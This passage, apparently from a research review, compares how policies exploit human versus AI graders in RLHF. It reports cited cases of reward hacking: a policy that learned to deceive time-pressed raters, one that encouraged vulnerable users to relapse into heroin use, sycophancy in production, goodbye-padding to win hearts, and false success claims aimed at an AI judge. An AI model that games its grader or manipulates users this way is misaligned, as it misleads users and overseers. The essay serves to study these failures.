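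The original team replied that truncation is common when computing power is limited. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people with no time to read it.

The critics' objection is serious because the paper presents its method as ordinary RLHF and doesn't mention these restrictions. If a policy can't work out the answer and the grader can't check it, training can teach the policy little except how to persuade. But the critics' rerun doesn't fully explain the original result. When they restored the restrictions in their rerun, accuracy dropped a lot but no longer fell as the reward rose. They also reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen's results are good evidence that a policy trained with a weak grader can learn behavior that fools people under time pressure, but poor evidence of how often normal training teaches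 this.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studies a policy trained on its users' reactions. In one scenario, users describe a temptation, such as returning to heroin, and some of them give positive feedback when the policy encourages them. When only 2% of users did so, the policy learned to recognize them from notes about their character and encouraged them while behaving normally with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't reveal the change.

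The usual remedies were unreliable. One was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a booking scenario, this stopped the policy from lying that a failed booking had succeeded, but the policy learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed.

Llama 3 8B played most of these users and was also the policy. The experiment therefore shows a policy exploiting an AI grader, an identical model prompted to behave like a vulnerable person. The share of vulnerable users was an assumption. The result still weakens Cotra's suggestion that evaluators with different biases make exploitation harder, because that works only if the policy can't tell who is grading. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit this way, since a policy normally knows nothing about them.

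### Cases from production and large training runs

Real users can also reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the GPT-4o update that flattered users. The update did well in automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release and decided to trust the users' reactions. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including the reward based on users' clicks, had combined to cause the problem.

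In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta fitted a reward model to the heart reactions that users leave on about 0.1% of messages. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score dropped. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and under heavy optimization the policy began closing its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

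The feedback came from people, but the grader was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model related to the policy. It had correctly learned that users tend to leave hearts around goodbyes. Relying on that pattern made its scores wrong once the policy could produce the goodbye itself.

Models can learn to exploit AI judges in similar ways. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict what a computer environment, such as a terminal, will show next. An AI judge scored each prediction on five qualities. The model learned to insert statements that an operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. The team responded by basing a tenth of the reward on programs that check correctness, telling the judge which parts had to match exactly, and hiding the model's reasoning from the judge. They don't report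 how common the false or unneeded claims of success became.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. It traces the increase to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin".

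During training, the habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, where it increased by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI suspects a loop in which rewarded answers became examples for later training. It doesn't say whether the grader was a reward model or an AI judge, so the case isn't evidence against either one specifically. It does show that an error can be too specific for anyone to think of testing for it, as with goblins in a test of judge bias.

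### Why a consistent grader can be easier to exploit

Researchers often describe human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias", according to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*. "Low-bias" understates human bias, since fake references and hearts sway people's judgments. But the difference in noise may matter more than it seems.

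In a sample of reward-model training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time. Suppose this preference is pure bias and a policy writes two answers that differ only in jargon. If a person picks the better answer, and the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, the jargon answer's average reward is 0.544 − 0.456 = 0.088. A reward model that has learned the same preference scores the jargon answer about 0.18 points higher, by the Bradley-Terry formula. This gap is small, but it is in the same direction every time, so in a GRPO group of two the jargon answer's advantage is always +1, about 11 times the average with human feedback. The effect would be smaller in a larger group with real differences in quality.

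A consistent grader can be easier to exploit even if it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose there are ten ways to disguise a failed attempt. Each person falls for two of them, but different people fall for different ones, so each trick works 20% of the time. An AI judge always falls for one trick and never for the other nine, so averaged over the ten, it is wrong half as often as people are. If honest attempts at a hard problem pass 30% of the time, they pass more often than any trick when people are grading. But one trick always works on the AI judge, and training will reinforce it if the policy ever tries it.

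The argument that a varied group of people is harder to exploit than one fixed grader depends on those people having different weaknesses. It fails when a trick works on nearly everyone, or when the policy can identify its rater, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The argument applies to RLHF as well as RLAIF, because fitting a reward model replaces the varied group with one fixed grader. A panel of AI judges restores only part of the variety, because the judges make many of the same errors.

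Automatic graders also give the policy many more attempts than human raters do. Han and colleagues ran about 10,000 training steps with a batch size of 128 and four answers per prompt, so their reward models scored roughly 5 million answers. A trick that appears in one answer out of 100,000 would have come up about 50 times in that training, but probably not at all in the 20,000 answers that *AlpacaFarm*'s crowd workers compared. Those comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each. At that price, having people compare the roughly 5 million answers in pairs would cost about $770,000, while *AlpacaFarm*'s simulated raters would cost about $15,000.

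An AI judge doesn't get tired, and it may know more about code or mathematics than a hired rater. A good judge should therefore create fewer divergent episodes where people would miss a mistake through haste or ignorance. The programmers in Wen's study, for example, wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program that failed only on large inputs could easily get past them. But a judge doesn't always use what it knows, as Zhou's experiments with answers shown in advance demonstrated.

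People are better placed to notice a pattern across many answers. A single mention of a goblin can be charming, and a grader that scores each answer separately can't detect that the mentions have become repetitive. Users and OpenAI's employees noticed because they kept seeing them. Similarly, GPT-4o's expert testers sensed a problem that the company wasn't measuring. But in both cases these people were outside the training loop, and their complaints didn't affect the reward until someone decided to act on them.

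### The missing head-to-head test

No published experiment appears to have trained the same policy under human and AI grading and used one independent gold label to measure how much the policy exploited each. Lee and colleagues matched the policies and reward models but measured only what people preferred. *AlpacaFarm* tracked overoptimization but used people to evaluate one set of policies and GPT-4 to evaluate the other.

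A matched test would use the same starting policy and prompts to compare four graders: a reward model trained on human labels, a reward model trained on the same number of AI labels, an AI judge scoring directly, and people scoring directly. An answer key, or experts with no time limit, would supply the gold labels. To count divergent episodes as well as exploits, researchers could also record how often each grader preferred the answer that the policy itself judged worse.

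Direct scoring by people is the condition researchers most often leave out, and without it a test can't separate the effect of human judgment from that of the reward model. Direct scoring needn't be very expensive on a small scale. A run like those in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* has 300 steps of 256 responses, or 76,800 in total. Comparing them in pairs at *AlpacaFarm*'s price would cost about $11,500.
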